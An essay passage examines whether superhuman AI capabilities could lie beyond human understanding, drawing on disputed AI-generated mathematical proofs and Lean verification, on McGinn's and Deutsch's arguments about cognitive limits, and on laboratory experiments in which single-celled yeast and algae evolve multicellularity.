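OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions, while Epoch withheld the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 11 of the 20 withheld problems and seven of the 28 that OpenAI could see. So there is no sign that access inflated that model's score, though this doesn't show whether access inflated Astra's.

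Every Tier 4 problem has an author who already knows the answer, so a model can get a high score without discovering anything new. A model that solves nearly all the problems has a breadth that few if any mathematicians could match. But the marking covers only final answers, so it doesn't show whether the model's reasoning was sound.

### Proofs that a computer can check

An open problem has no answer key, so someone has to check the proof. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* presented a model's attempts at ten research problems set by experts in their own fields. OpenAI acknowledged that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reported that, after feedback from experts, the company thought at least five were probably right. One attempt it had earlier expressed confidence in turned out to be wrong.

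Experts also have to check that a result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from the list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. As The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explained, the model had found published solutions that the keeper of the list had missed.

Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, reduces the need to trust a proof's author or reviewer. The author states a theorem in Lean's exact notation and writes the proof as a series of steps. Lean rejects the proof unless every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, definitions or earlier steps. An author can leave a gap by writing "sorry", but Lean reports it.

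In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had each been open for at least ten years. Quartz (2026) reported that they came with a 249-page manuscript and Lean proofs containing no "sorry", the placeholder for an unproved step. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI attributed the arguments to its model and took responsibility for their correctness. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported that the results ranged from high-dimensional geometry to cryptography, and that Anthropic and Google had also announced mathematical advances.

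Even when Lean accepts every step of a proof, people still have to decide whether the formal statement means what they think it means. Suppose someone states Goldbach's conjecture in Lean but mistakenly defines "prime" to include every odd number. This formal statement has an easy proof, because every even number greater than two is one plus another odd number. Lean would accept the proof, but the actual conjecture would still be unproved.

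This became a practical problem after 8 September 2026, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that, by the company's account, finding the solution took 88 hours and formalising and verifying it took 17. In October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't match the accompanying paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. Mathematicians studying the paper may therefore be studying a proof that Lean has never checked.

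There is also a dispute about how much of the work was the model's own. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied this. If the allegation is true, the solution is weaker evidence of what a machine can discover unaided.

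### The manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced on 372 problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported, citing the repository, that about 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs. The remaining doubt about these results is mostly whether the formal statements match the written claims.

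Experts had reviewed far less. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts close to his field. He considered seven relevant and found only one with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. An independent panel of mathematicians had advised OpenAI on the release but not endorsed the findings.

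Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day of their release. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* explains that a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others.

Where there is neither a Lean proof nor an expert's verdict, readers have only the company's word. Mathematicians have also not yet accepted the most famous claims. These include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Another is that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis.

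On 26 October, OpenAI announced more results. It claimed a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The conjecture concerns turning an infinitely thin needle in as little space as possible, and mathematicians had proved it only up to three dimensions. OpenAI also claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjectured limit on how fast any program can solve certain hard problems. It published the model's output on both so that experts could begin examining it.

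OpenAI's third claim that day was that it had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in the strict mathematical sense. Proving this is part of another Millennium Prize problem. The company gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who at first kept it private and later released the Lean code with an assessment. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post, argues that the code proves only a weak form of existence, which the official problem statement does not accept as a solution unless other properties are also proved. If this is right, Lean has confirmed a real theorem that falls short of what the prize requires.

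The committee has since also released the full manuscript. Another post on the same blog, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, complains that the assessments mainly compare the Lean code with the written claims and are highly incomplete for the parts beyond pure Yang–Mills theory. The blogger is openly hostile to the whole exercise, but other mathematicians can check the objection about weak existence against the problem's published wording.

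Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* that some of the problems behind the October results were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suggested that the model had posed these problems itself. If so, nobody specified those results in advance, but a specialist can still read a theorem's statement and Lean can still check its proof. People can therefore recognise a mathematical achievement that they neither produced nor requested. This counts against premise 3, which would make such achievements impossible to describe.

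### Knowing that a theorem is true and knowing why

*n*³ − *n* is a multiple of six for every whole number *n*. Checking the six possible remainders when *n* is divided by six proves this, but doesn't show why it is true.

Another proof rewrites *n*³ − *n* as (*n* − 1) × *n* × (*n* + 1), which is the product of three whole numbers in a row. At least one of them is even and exactly one is a multiple of three, so the product is a multiple of six. Someone who understands this proof can extend it to five whole numbers in a row. These include a multiple of five, a multiple of four and another even number, as well as a multiple of three, so their product is always a multiple of 120. The first proof is also correct, but it doesn't suggest this new result.

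In 1976, long before language models, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. Georges Gonthier later verified a version of the proof with Coq, a program similar to Lean. There is now little doubt that the theorem is true, but many mathematicians still want a proof that explains why four colours are enough.

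Many of the October manuscripts are hard to understand because they are badly written. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote that a senior colleague had found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible, and would have put it "straight into the bin" as a journal editor. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI slop. Bad writing can obscure even simple ideas, so these complaints don't show that the mathematics itself is beyond people.

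A few weeks is also a short time to understand a major proof. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and experts took until 2006 to write out the details. Perelman could answer questions about his proof, and mathematicians can now ask AI systems to explain the new ones. Within hours of the Yang–Mills code being released, other groups were using AI agents to write their own accounts of the argument. Nobody has yet tested whether mathematicians who read such accounts can apply the ideas to new problems, as the grandmasters tried to do in chess.

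None of these cases shows that a result is beyond human understanding in principle. Each step of a Lean proof applies a rule that a person can learn, so a person can follow any single step, though perhaps not the whole proof. Checking a billion steps at one per second would take almost 32 years without sleep, and the reader might then know that the theorem was true without understanding any better why.

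## Whether anything lies beyond human understanding

Premise 3 of the objection concerns capabilities that people can't conceive of at all, not just proofs that are too long to take in. It isn't obvious that any such capabilities exist. The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks that nature contains at least one thing that human minds will never grasp. The physicist David Deutsch thinks the opposite, that people can understand anything that any mind can, given enough time and memory. He calls this universality. If Deutsch is right, premise 3 applies to nothing, and the objection depends entirely on its claim about imaginable capabilities.

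### Cognitive closure

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), McGinn calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property if it can't form the concepts needed to grasp that property. A monkey's mind is presumably closed to the property of being an electron, but electrons still exist. Human minds also evolved, and McGinn sees no reason to expect them to be able to grasp every property.

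A mind can notice a problem even if it can't understand the solution. McGinn imagines a mind that forms ideas only by copying what it perceives, as Hume thought human minds do. Such a mind could see iron rust and wonder why, but it could never form the concept of an atom, so chemistry would always puzzle it.

McGinn thinks people are in this position about consciousness. He argues that some property of the brain must explain how it produces conscious experience, but that we cannot form a concept of that property. Introspection shows us our experiences but not how they depend on the brain, and when we observe the brain we find only things arranged in space, which he thinks could never make the link intelligible. Scientists can infer things they can't see, such as molecules, to explain what they observe. But McGinn argues that explaining the physical behaviour of a brain never requires more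 than further physical properties, so this kind of inference won't lead to the missing property either.

McGinn writes that our descendants could have much larger frontal lobes and still fail to solve the mind-body problem, if they still formed their concepts from perception and introspection. On this view, many possible superintelligences would be as baffled as we are. A mind that solved the problem might have to think about brains the way people think about numbers, and McGinn leaves open whether any mind could.

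McGinn is nevertheless certain that the property exists, because brains do produce consciousness, and that there is nothing miraculous about it. A mind that could grasp the link between brain and experience would find it no more remarkable than the link between the liver and bile. This counts against premise 4, that a claim about something nobody can specify deserves no more belief than a miracle. If McGinn is right, people can have good reason to believe in a thing they can't conceive of, because they can observe its effects. Believers in a future superintelligence don't have evidence of that kind.

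Others had made related claims. In *Reflections on Language* (1975), the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which they are not. The philosopher Jerry Fodor wrote of "epistemic boundedness" in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). Thomas Nagel, in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), argued that what exists doesn't depend on what we can think about, so there may be properties we can never grasp. Nagel was more hopeful than McGinn about consciousness, and speculated that people might learn to describe experiences in terms that can be understood without having had them.

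### Having a theory without grasping it

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, reply that McGinn confuses having a theory that represents the world correctly with grasping a theory so that it makes intuitive sense. Astronomers once grasped Ptolemy's theory that the Sun goes round the Earth, but the theory was false. In quantum mechanics, physicists may have a correct theory that they don't grasp. They can calculate accurately with a particle that is in two places at once, even if nobody has an intuitive sense of what that means.

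According to Vlerick and Boudry, McGinn's evidence is mostly that consciousness bewilders us. This suggests that we would find the true theory hard to grasp, but it doesn't show that we could never discover it, write it down and test it. They add that they have only answered McGinn's argument and have not shown that nothing lies beyond the human mind.

Their reply doesn't fully answer McGinn's point about inference, which is about where concepts come from. But electron spin may be a counterexample to his point. An electron has to turn through 720 degrees, not 360, to return to its original state, and no spinning top behaves like that. Physicists formed this concept with the help of mathematics, not just by imagining a smaller version of something they had seen. McGinn accepts that mathematical concepts don't seem to come from perception or introspection, so mathematics might let us form concepts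 in a way he overlooks.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett complained in a 1991 review, which Vlerick and Boudry quote, that McGinn had set a limit to human powers without looking at the concepts of people who had "armed themselves with the new technology". In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), Dennett added that monkeys aren't baffled by electrons, because they can't understand the question. People who can ask how the brain produces consciousness are already in a better position than the monkeys. He also pointed out that Chomsky and Fodor think people can understand any of the infinitely many sentences of their language, and asked why people couldn't then understand the series of sentences that sets out the solution.

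McGinn's example of an imaginary mind that wonders about rust is a reply to the point about monkeys, because that mind understands a question it can never answer. The argument from language is also too hasty. A reader can follow every sentence of a long proof without seeing why the theorem is true, and some grammatical sentences are too long for anyone to finish.

Yet Dennett was right that we shouldn't judge what people can understand by what one person can do unaided. Nobody can see radio waves, but astronomers make maps with them. In 2015 physicists published a measurement of the Higgs boson's mass in a paper with 5,154 authors, none of whom needed to understand every part of the two detectors. Instruments, notation and colleagues can make up for weak senses and short memories. It is less clear that they can supply a concept that no one in the group can form.

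### Deutsch's argument

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch argued that no such concept exists. The astronomer Martin Rees had suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch's answer, which the discussion thread *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes at length, has five steps:

1. Computers are universal. Given enough time and memory, any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can.
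2. The human brain is a general-purpose computer.
3. The brain can therefore differ from the hardware of any other thinker only in speed and memory.
4. People can make up for a lack of speed and memory with tools. Deutsch quotes a remark of Einstein's, "My pencil and I are more clever than I."
5. If someone claims that there is a further difference, which no tool could make up, they are claiming that the world is not explicable. This is "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural".

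Deutsch regards universality as a discovery about physics. He told the investor Naval Ravikant in *The Deutsch Files II* (2024) that aliens might have faster computers with more memory, "but that's it", unless quantum theory is wrong. The same physics would rule out a halting oracle. In an earlier interview, Naval's *David Deutsch* (2023), he extended the argument from computing to the creation of knowledge, saying that no method could be more powerful than the human one.

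A brain is not strictly universal because its memory is finite. One contributor to the thread objected that limited memory also limits which theories a mind can entertain. Another replied that people can create more memory whenever they need it. A person can indeed continue a calculation on another sheet of paper, but extra memory of this kind may not help with understanding, which seems to require having many things in mind at once.

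Another possibility is that some kinds of understanding need special hardware. Deutsch considered this in *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Suppose love depends on a particular part of the brain, and someone is born without it. That part works by sending electrical signals and adjusting chemicals, so an artificial device could compute the same signals and do the same job. With the device installed, the person could feel love.

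But a device like that, unlike a pencil, changes the mind that uses it. Deutsch also told Patel that one could probably give an ape a fully human intellect by making intricate changes to its neurons, though he thought this would be highly immoral. If being able to understand something includes understanding it after such changes, then Rees's chimpanzee can understand quantum theory. Deutsch's claim would then be true of chimpanzees as well as people, and we would learn little from it about what either can understand as they are.

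Deutsch treats people differently from apes because people already have the software for creating explanations and apes don't. But then universal hardware can't be what makes people able to understand everything, since an ape's brain may be universal too. He needs a separate argument that human software has no limits.

Another contributor to the thread argued that running a program isn't the same as understanding it. His example was the Ackermann function, which has a short definition but grows so fast that its value for the inputs 4 and 2 has 19,729 digits. With unlimited paper and time, he could compute the value for 5 and 5 by following the rules, but this would have little to do with understanding the result. John Searle made a similar point in 1980 with a man who answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions, without knowing any Chinese. One reply to Searle is that the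 man and the instructions together understand Chinese. Even if that is correct, the man himself doesn't, and a person who carries out a superintelligence's program by hand might understand as little of its thinking as the man does of Chinese.

A defender of Deutsch pointed out that Deutsch doesn't treat computing and explaining as the same ability. This is a fair reading of the book, but it means the argument's first four steps are not enough without the fifth.

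### Explicable to whom

The fifth step equates "people can't explain this" with "this has no explanation". McGinn holds that people can't explain consciousness but that it does have an explanation. Chimpanzees can't understand quantum theory, but that doesn't make it supernatural. The same would be true of a theory that only some other kind of mind could understand.

Deutsch's deeper complaint is that such claims are arbitrary. According to *Book Review*, a summary of his book, he thinks a good explanation accounts for what people observe and is hard to vary. People can answer any question with "it is beyond human understanding." Deutsch told Patel that people could just as well say that a robot had replaced Patel a minute earlier and would recite a script for the next few minutes. He thinks anyone who calls something impossible has to explain why.

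This is a good reason to keep looking for an explanation of consciousness, or of anything else. But Rees wasn't trying to explain anything. He said only that some aspects of reality could be beyond our understanding, and Deutsch replied with the much stronger claim that none can be. McGinn does what Deutsch asks, because he uses an account of how people form concepts to explain why they can't find the missing property. His explanation isn't arbitrary, though it may be wrong.

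Deutsch also conceded to Patel that no experiment could refute his own view that all interesting problems are soluble. He told Horgan, in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, that "nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery". "Interesting" and "worth understanding" need meanings that don't depend on whether a problem can be solved. Otherwise someone could dismiss any counterexample by deciding that a problem nobody can solve was never interesting.

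The science journalist John Horgan had earlier sided with Rees in Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*. He argued that natural selection designed us to reproduce, not to understand black holes, and that physicists accept quantum mechanics because it works, not because it makes sense to them. The point about evolution is weaker than it looks, because people can play the piano even though natural selection didn't design them for that either. We can't conclude that people lack an ability just because it had no use on the savannah.

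### Explanations that are too long or too hard to find

Even if people could in principle understand anything, they might not live long enough to understand some things. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day gets through about seven billion words in 80 years. If the shortest version of an explanation were ten billion words long, nobody could finish it. Two people could read half each, but then neither would know how the halves fit together.

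Mathematicians can construct a far more extreme case. Gödel announced in 1936 that an extra assumption can shorten some proofs enormously. In a standard example, a fairly short statement, S, amounts to "S has no proof from the usual axioms of arithmetic with fewer than 10^100 symbols". If S had a proof that short, S would be false, and the axioms would have proved a falsehood. So if the axioms never prove falsehoods, S is true. S can also be proved from the axioms by checking that no string of fewer than 10^100 symbols is a proof of S. But any proof of S from the axioms has at least 10^100 symbols, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms.

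Nobody will ever read a proof of S from those axioms. Yet anyone who followed the previous paragraph knows that S is true, assuming the axioms never prove falsehoods, which can't be proved from the axioms themselves. An explanation that is far too long in one form may therefore be short in another, once people find the right idea. This gives Deutsch's view some support, but there may be long explanations that have no short form.

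Deutsch distinguishes limits on human understanding from limits on what a mind can compute. He told Patel that no computer could simulate the whole universe, but only because it would run out of time and memory. He also expects people to speed up their own thinking with any technology that makes machines think faster. Patel doubted that people could expand their brains so easily, and nobody has yet done anything like it.

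Being able to follow an explanation also doesn't imply being able to find it. Suppose a clerk writes down every string of symbols in order of length and checks whether each one is a proof. Given unlimited time, he will prove every theorem that follows from his axioms, so in that sense he can prove everything mathematicians can prove from them. But with an alphabet of 100 symbols, there are 10^100 strings of 50 symbols. If he had checked a billion strings a second since the Big Bang, he would have checked about 4 × 10^26.

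Deutsch thinks that people discover things by guessing at explanations and criticising their guesses. But some people guess much better than others, and a machine might guess better than any of them.

### Patel's question about people who can't read

Patel asked Deutsch whether everyone can explain what the cleverest people can. Patel said that between 21 and 24 per cent of Americans scored at the lowest level in a national literacy survey, meaning they couldn't find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether these people could have invented quantum computing.

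Deutsch replied that if the figure is 24 per cent, the cause can't be defective hardware. He thinks hardware matters only when people have brain damage or reach the limits of their speed and memory. He attributed the difference to software, meaning what people have learned and want to learn. His friend Brett Hall would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to study. Some of Deutsch's relatives had to emigrate and quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. He argued that people who can't read a driving licence are in something like a different culture, and that they could understand quantum computing if they learned enough of the culture that produced it.

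Patel said that the IQ scores of identical twins adopted by different families have a correlation of 0.8, about the same as when one person takes the test on two different days. Deutsch suggested that the twins might share some trait that leads adults to treat them alike, perhaps between ages three and a half and four and a half, without anyone noticing. Patel objected that researchers have not identified any such trait. By Deutsch's own standard this is a poor explanation, because an unknown trait could account for almost any result. Deutsch answered that the hardware theory doesn't explain how the similarity arises either.

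Patel's figures measure how well people do on tests, and Deutsch's claim is about what they could learn in principle, so neither refutes the other. If Deutsch is right that software alone can explain the difference between an adult who can't add up a deposit slip and the inventors of quantum computing, then a machine with better software could be as far ahead of those inventors as they are of that adult, even if they could eventually understand everything it did.

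### Superior intelligence or superior equipment

Some critics accept that machines may become vastly faster and better informed than people, but would call such machines "super-equipped" instead of superintelligent. They compare them to a crane, which lifts more than a person can but is still only lifting. In a 2026 version of this argument, any system has exactly eight ways to deal with conflicting demands and limited resources, and better hardware makes it more efficient at these eight but never adds a ninth.

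Deutsch also thinks that machines will have no kind of thought that people lack, but his argument from universality rests on the theory of computation rather than on a list. The argument from eight ways depends on the list being complete, and its defence rests partly on the difficulty of conceiving of a ninth way, which is weak evidence that there isn't one.

The argument also depends on distinguishing a thinker from its equipment. Einstein would still be Einstein without his pencil, but a computer's memory and processors are part of the thinker, since without them nothing would be left to do the thinking.

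More memory can also change what a mind notices. People can keep roughly seven items in mind at once, which gives 21 pairs to compare. A machine that kept 7,000 items in mind would have 24,496,500 pairs. A person with a notebook could compare those pairs too, but at one a second it would take more than nine months without sleep. If the important connection were between three items, checking every group of three at that rate would take about 1,800 years. The machine would therefore make discoveries that the person never would, even though the person could do each step.

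Defenders of the argument propose a further test, under which a result isn't a product of intelligence if the machine can't explain it to people with enough time and background knowledge. But the factors a machine finds for a large number can be correct even if no one can follow how it found them. Defenders also expect familiar mistakes to do much more damage at a machine's speed and scale, so they don't claim that super-equipped machines would be safe. Like premise 2, their argument is therefore partly about what to call a machine that greatly outperforms people.

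### Wolpert's questions

The physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert, whose theorem about search Hoel used against superintelligence, has argued that a great deal is probably beyond human understanding. *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (Wolpert, 2022) begins with an argument from evolution. Brains use a lot of energy for their weight, so natural selection should have given our ancestors little more intelligence than they needed to survive. He argues that it would be surprising if that were also enough to understand all of reality.

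He adds a statistical argument, which he admits is crude. Every other species that has ever lived was unable to understand some part of reality, so people probably are too. Under Laplace's rule of succession, if *n* cases have all had the same outcome, the chance that the next will have it too is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With a billion species, the chance that humans are the exception is about one in a billion. But the same calculation would make it almost certain that humans can't build telescopes, because no other species has. The rule suits people poorly because we already know they are unusual in the respect that matters.

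Wolpert's most original argument starts from the fact that every mathematical proof, like every sentence of a human language, is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet. Chomsky and Dennett marvelled that such a language allows an unlimited number of sentences, but Wolpert is struck by how restrictive it is. He argues that either reality fits the form of human language by lucky coincidence, or some aspects of reality don't fit it and we therefore can't conceive of them. He asks what mathematics would be like if its proofs were infinitely long, or if they were not sequences at all.

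Finite strings may be less of a restriction than Wolpert suggests. A digital photograph or recording of a symphony is a finite string of symbols. In 1981, the physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived a finite limit on how much information a region of finite size and energy can contain. If the limit holds, someone could in principle write down the state of any mind of finite size, including a superhuman one, as a finite string. Wolpert could reply that people might be unable to make sense of the string, just as nobody can see a face in a list of a million numbers.

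Wolpert also suggests that we may lack some concept that is as necessary for understanding reality as the concept of a question. We may be unable to conceive of it, just as a paramecium, which has only one cell, can't conceive of asking a question. Wolpert acknowledges that this possibility makes his own essay suspect, since it consists entirely of questions and sentences. He compares himself to mathematicians, who trust their theorems although they can't prove from within their system that it is free of contradictions.

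A sceptic might compare these inconceivable things to ghosts, which nobody can prove don't exist. Wolpert answers that they could have effects that we observe without understanding. For example, what looks to us like chance in quantum mechanics might make sense to a more capable mind. He also suggests that people might find out whether such things exist by extending their own brains, or by asking intelligent aliens they meet or more intelligent successors they create, whether living or artificial.

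If such a successor answered yes, we would have its word that something lies beyond us, but we still wouldn't know what. We could give it tasks and see whether it did things that nobody can explain, much as the colour-blind man tests a woman's ability to tell red from green. If it did, that would be evidence of an ability we lack. It wouldn't show that we could never understand that ability, because a later generation might find a concept we had missed.

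### Minds that nobody could interpret

Donald Davidson would have doubted that anyone could identify a mind whose thinking we couldn't understand at all. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he argued that nothing could be evidence of a language that we can't translate. To treat a series of sounds as speech, we have to work out what the speaker believes and means, which we can only do by assuming that most of the speaker's beliefs are true by our own standards. If every attempt fails, we have no reason to think that the sounds are speech. We can make sense of particular disagreements and gaps only if we agree on most other things.

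Nagel replied by imagining a world in which nobody develops beyond the mental age of nine. One of these people wonders whether the universe contains things that none of them could ever understand. Another uses Davidson's argument to tell him that this is not a real possibility. The second person would be wrong, because none of them could understand general relativity. Nagel saw no reason to think we are in a better position than they are.

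Nagel's example shows that one mind can recognise another that it only partly understands. The nine-year-olds could talk to Einstein about the weather and his violin, and they would have plenty of evidence that he was a thinker, even though they couldn't follow his theory. A superintelligence might likewise discuss most things in good English. Davidson's argument applies to a mind that shares nothing with ours, which Bostrom's definition doesn't require. Even a machine that shared nothing with us would give us evidence of its ability if it kept factoring enormous numbers, whether or not we could say what it believed.

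The philosopher David Roden went further in *Posthuman Life* (2014), rejecting the idea that any possible agent must be one that people could interpret. He argued that we don't fully understand even our own experience. For instance, people can tell apart two very similar shades of red when they see them together, but can't remember or identify either shade later. If we learn so little about our own minds by reflecting on them, we can't learn what every possible mind must be like that way. Roden concluded that we can't work out in advance how posthumans would think, and that the only way to find out is to make them or become them.

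Roden nevertheless defined posthumans as descendants of humans, or of human technology, that have become able to live and act independently of human society. People could observe whether this had happened without understanding any of the posthumans' thoughts.

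## The analogy with single-celled organisms and multicellular life

If Roden is right that nobody can work out in advance how posthumans would think, a critic may ask why anyone should expect such minds at all. One reply points to the history of life. Life began as single cells, and no cell could have foreseen a bird or a mathematician. Set out as an argument, the reply is this:

1. Single-celled organisms could not have foreseen what multicellular bodies would do.
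2. Multicellular bodies arose anyway.
3. A capability can therefore arise even if nothing alive beforehand could have foreseen it.
4. Our failure to foresee superhuman capabilities is therefore no evidence against them.

Commenters on the second round of Aaronson's debate with Pinker made similar comparisons. One suggested that digital minds might communicate by creating new kinds of experience and passing them to each other, which would be as incomprehensible to us as language is to animals. Another thought that an aeroplane would not greatly shock an ancient Greek, since people had imagined flying for thousands of years, but that he could not comprehend a virtual-reality headset.

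Steps 1 and 2 support step 3, which is enough to refute the stronger version of the objection, that whatever people can't conceive is impossible. Step 4 is harder to justify because it assumes that the relation between people and superhuman minds is roughly like the one between cells and bodies.

### How cells came to form bodies

Multicellular life has evolved from single-celled ancestors dozens of times, according to Herron, Borin and colleagues (2019) in *De novo origins of multicellularity in response to predation*. Animals, land plants, fungi, red algae and brown algae each descend from a different single-celled ancestor. Most origins led only to fairly simple organisms. In 2011, the palaeontologist Andrew Knoll counted six groups that had evolved complex bodies.

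Living in a group gives cells new opportunities to communicate, cooperate and specialise, as Boyd, Rosenzweig and Herron (2018) point out in *Analysis of motility in multicellular Chlamydomonas reinhardtii evolved under predation*. In a human body, some cells carry signals, others contract, and only eggs and sperm pass their genes to the next generation. Libby, Ratcliff and colleagues (2014), in *Geometry Shapes Evolution of Early Multicellularity*, call this reproductive specialisation an intriguing result of some major changes in evolution, and say nobody knows how it begins.

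Cells that live together can do better by specialising. Suppose that a cell has two tasks, surviving and reproducing. A specialist scores 10 at one task and 0 at the other, while a generalist scores 3 at each. Suppose also that success is the total survival score multiplied by the total reproduction score. A generalist living alone has a success of 9, and a specialist living alone has 0. Two generalists living together have totals of 6 and 6, which gives 36, while two specialists of opposite kinds have totals of 10 and 10, which gives 100.

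Biologists call this trade-off convex because a cell that divides its effort equally gets less than half of a specialist's score at each task. With a concave trade-off, generalists might score 7 at each task, and a pair of them would have a success of 196 and beat the specialists. So specialisation depends on the shape of the trade-off as well as on living in a group.

### Clusters in the laboratory

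Brewer's yeast normally grows as single cells. In 2012 William Ratcliff and colleagues grew it in a nutrient-rich liquid and repeatedly moved only the bottom part of the liquid to a fresh container. Clusters sink faster than single cells, so this favoured yeast that stuck together. *Competing metabolic strategies in a multilevel selection model* recounts that snowflake-shaped clusters dominated the populations after a few transfers. The clusters reproduced by releasing smaller clusters instead of separating into single cells.

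Single-celled organisms can become multicellular through very small changes. According to *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast*, snowflake clusters can evolve in as little as seven days, through a single mutation that stops new cells from separating from their mother cells. As a cluster grows, the strain between its cells breaks it into pieces, each of which grows into a new cluster. The cells in a cluster usually all descend from one cell, so they are nearly identical genetically and there is little evolutionary conflict between them. Some cells also die, which helps the cluster break up, and *Aspects of Multicellularity in Saccharomyces cerevisiae Yeast* describes this as a simple division of labour.

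*Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence* repeated the procedure with a dairy yeast whose lineage separated from that of brewer's yeast about 100 million years ago. Every day for 60 days, the experimenters let each culture settle for seven minutes and kept the bottom 6.7 per cent. Clusters had evolved in all ten populations by the tenth round.

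However, brewer's yeast is not ideal for testing how multicellular life began, because it has multicellular ancestors and its clusters are a return to an older way of life. *Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity* also stresses that selecting for fast sinking isn't meant to imitate any particular natural environment.

Herron and colleagues avoided both problems. They used *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii*, a green alga with no multicellular ancestors, and exposed it to a natural threat, *Paramecium*. This predator filters its food from the water and can't swallow large prey. They grew five populations of algae with the predator and others without it, transferring them to fresh containers every week for 50 weeks. Clusters evolved in two of the five populations with predators and in none of the others.

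In the three strains with the largest clusters, a typical cluster had about six cells, and some clusters released groups of up to 64. The strains stayed multicellular through four years in the laboratory without predators. In a test with a different predator, a rotifer, single-celled strains suffered about two and a half times as much predation as multicellular ones. But the clusters couldn't swim. The wild alga also makes temporary clusters under some conditions, so the ability to form them was not entirely new.

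| Organism | What favoured large size | Populations that formed clusters | Generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brewer's yeast | Sinking quickly | Consistently across populations | Within 300 |
| Dairy yeast | Sinking quickly | 10 of 10 | About 70 |
| *Chlorella*, another green alga | A predator | About 70 per cent | Within 100 |
| *Chlamydomonas* | A predator | 2 of 5 | About 750 |

These experiments show that ordinary selection can produce the first step quickly. None of the clusters has anything like a nerve or an eye, so the experiments don't show how likely the later steps are.

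### Cells did not try to foresee anything

A bacterium could not have foreseen the eye because, like a pebble, it has no concepts. The analogy therefore gives no example of a mind trying to imagine multicellular life and failing.

A cell can't conceive of anything, possible or not, so its failure to conceive of something is no evidence that the thing is impossible. People have sometimes described machines long before anyone built them, so their failure to conceive of something may be weak evidence. We can't use the example of the cells to judge how strong that evidence is.

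In the 1998 email debate about Vinge's ideas, the programmer Hal Finney noticed the same problem with a comparison between people and insects. If posthumans will be to us as we are to insects, it seems that we can't understand them at all. But insects may not understand anything, so we learn little about people from the fact that insects don't understand them. Finney suggested asking instead whether the model of the world that guides insects' behaviour predicts people well enough for the insects' own purposes.

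Finney thought that simple animals can respond to people reasonably well without understanding them. A butterfly avoids large animals, which helps protect it from people who would try to catch it. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have lived off people very successfully without knowing anything about human plans. He thought we might likewise draw some simple, correct conclusions about posthumans, even if most of their mental life were beyond us. He suggested that Hanson's arguments from selection and evolution might be an example.

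Finney's version is better than the one about cells because it doesn't treat understanding as all or nothing. But an insect's model works only where people behave like other large animals, so a flea can't use it to anticipate flea powder. Insects can adapt to such things only after many have died. Some German cockroaches, for instance, evolved an aversion to glucose after pest controllers put it in poisoned bait. A few sound rules about a stronger mind might therefore fail when that mind does something new.

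### What an informed observer could have predicted

Step 1 is more interesting if we replace the cells with a scientist who knows chemistry and natural selection but has seen only single-celled life. She could have predicted some of what followed.

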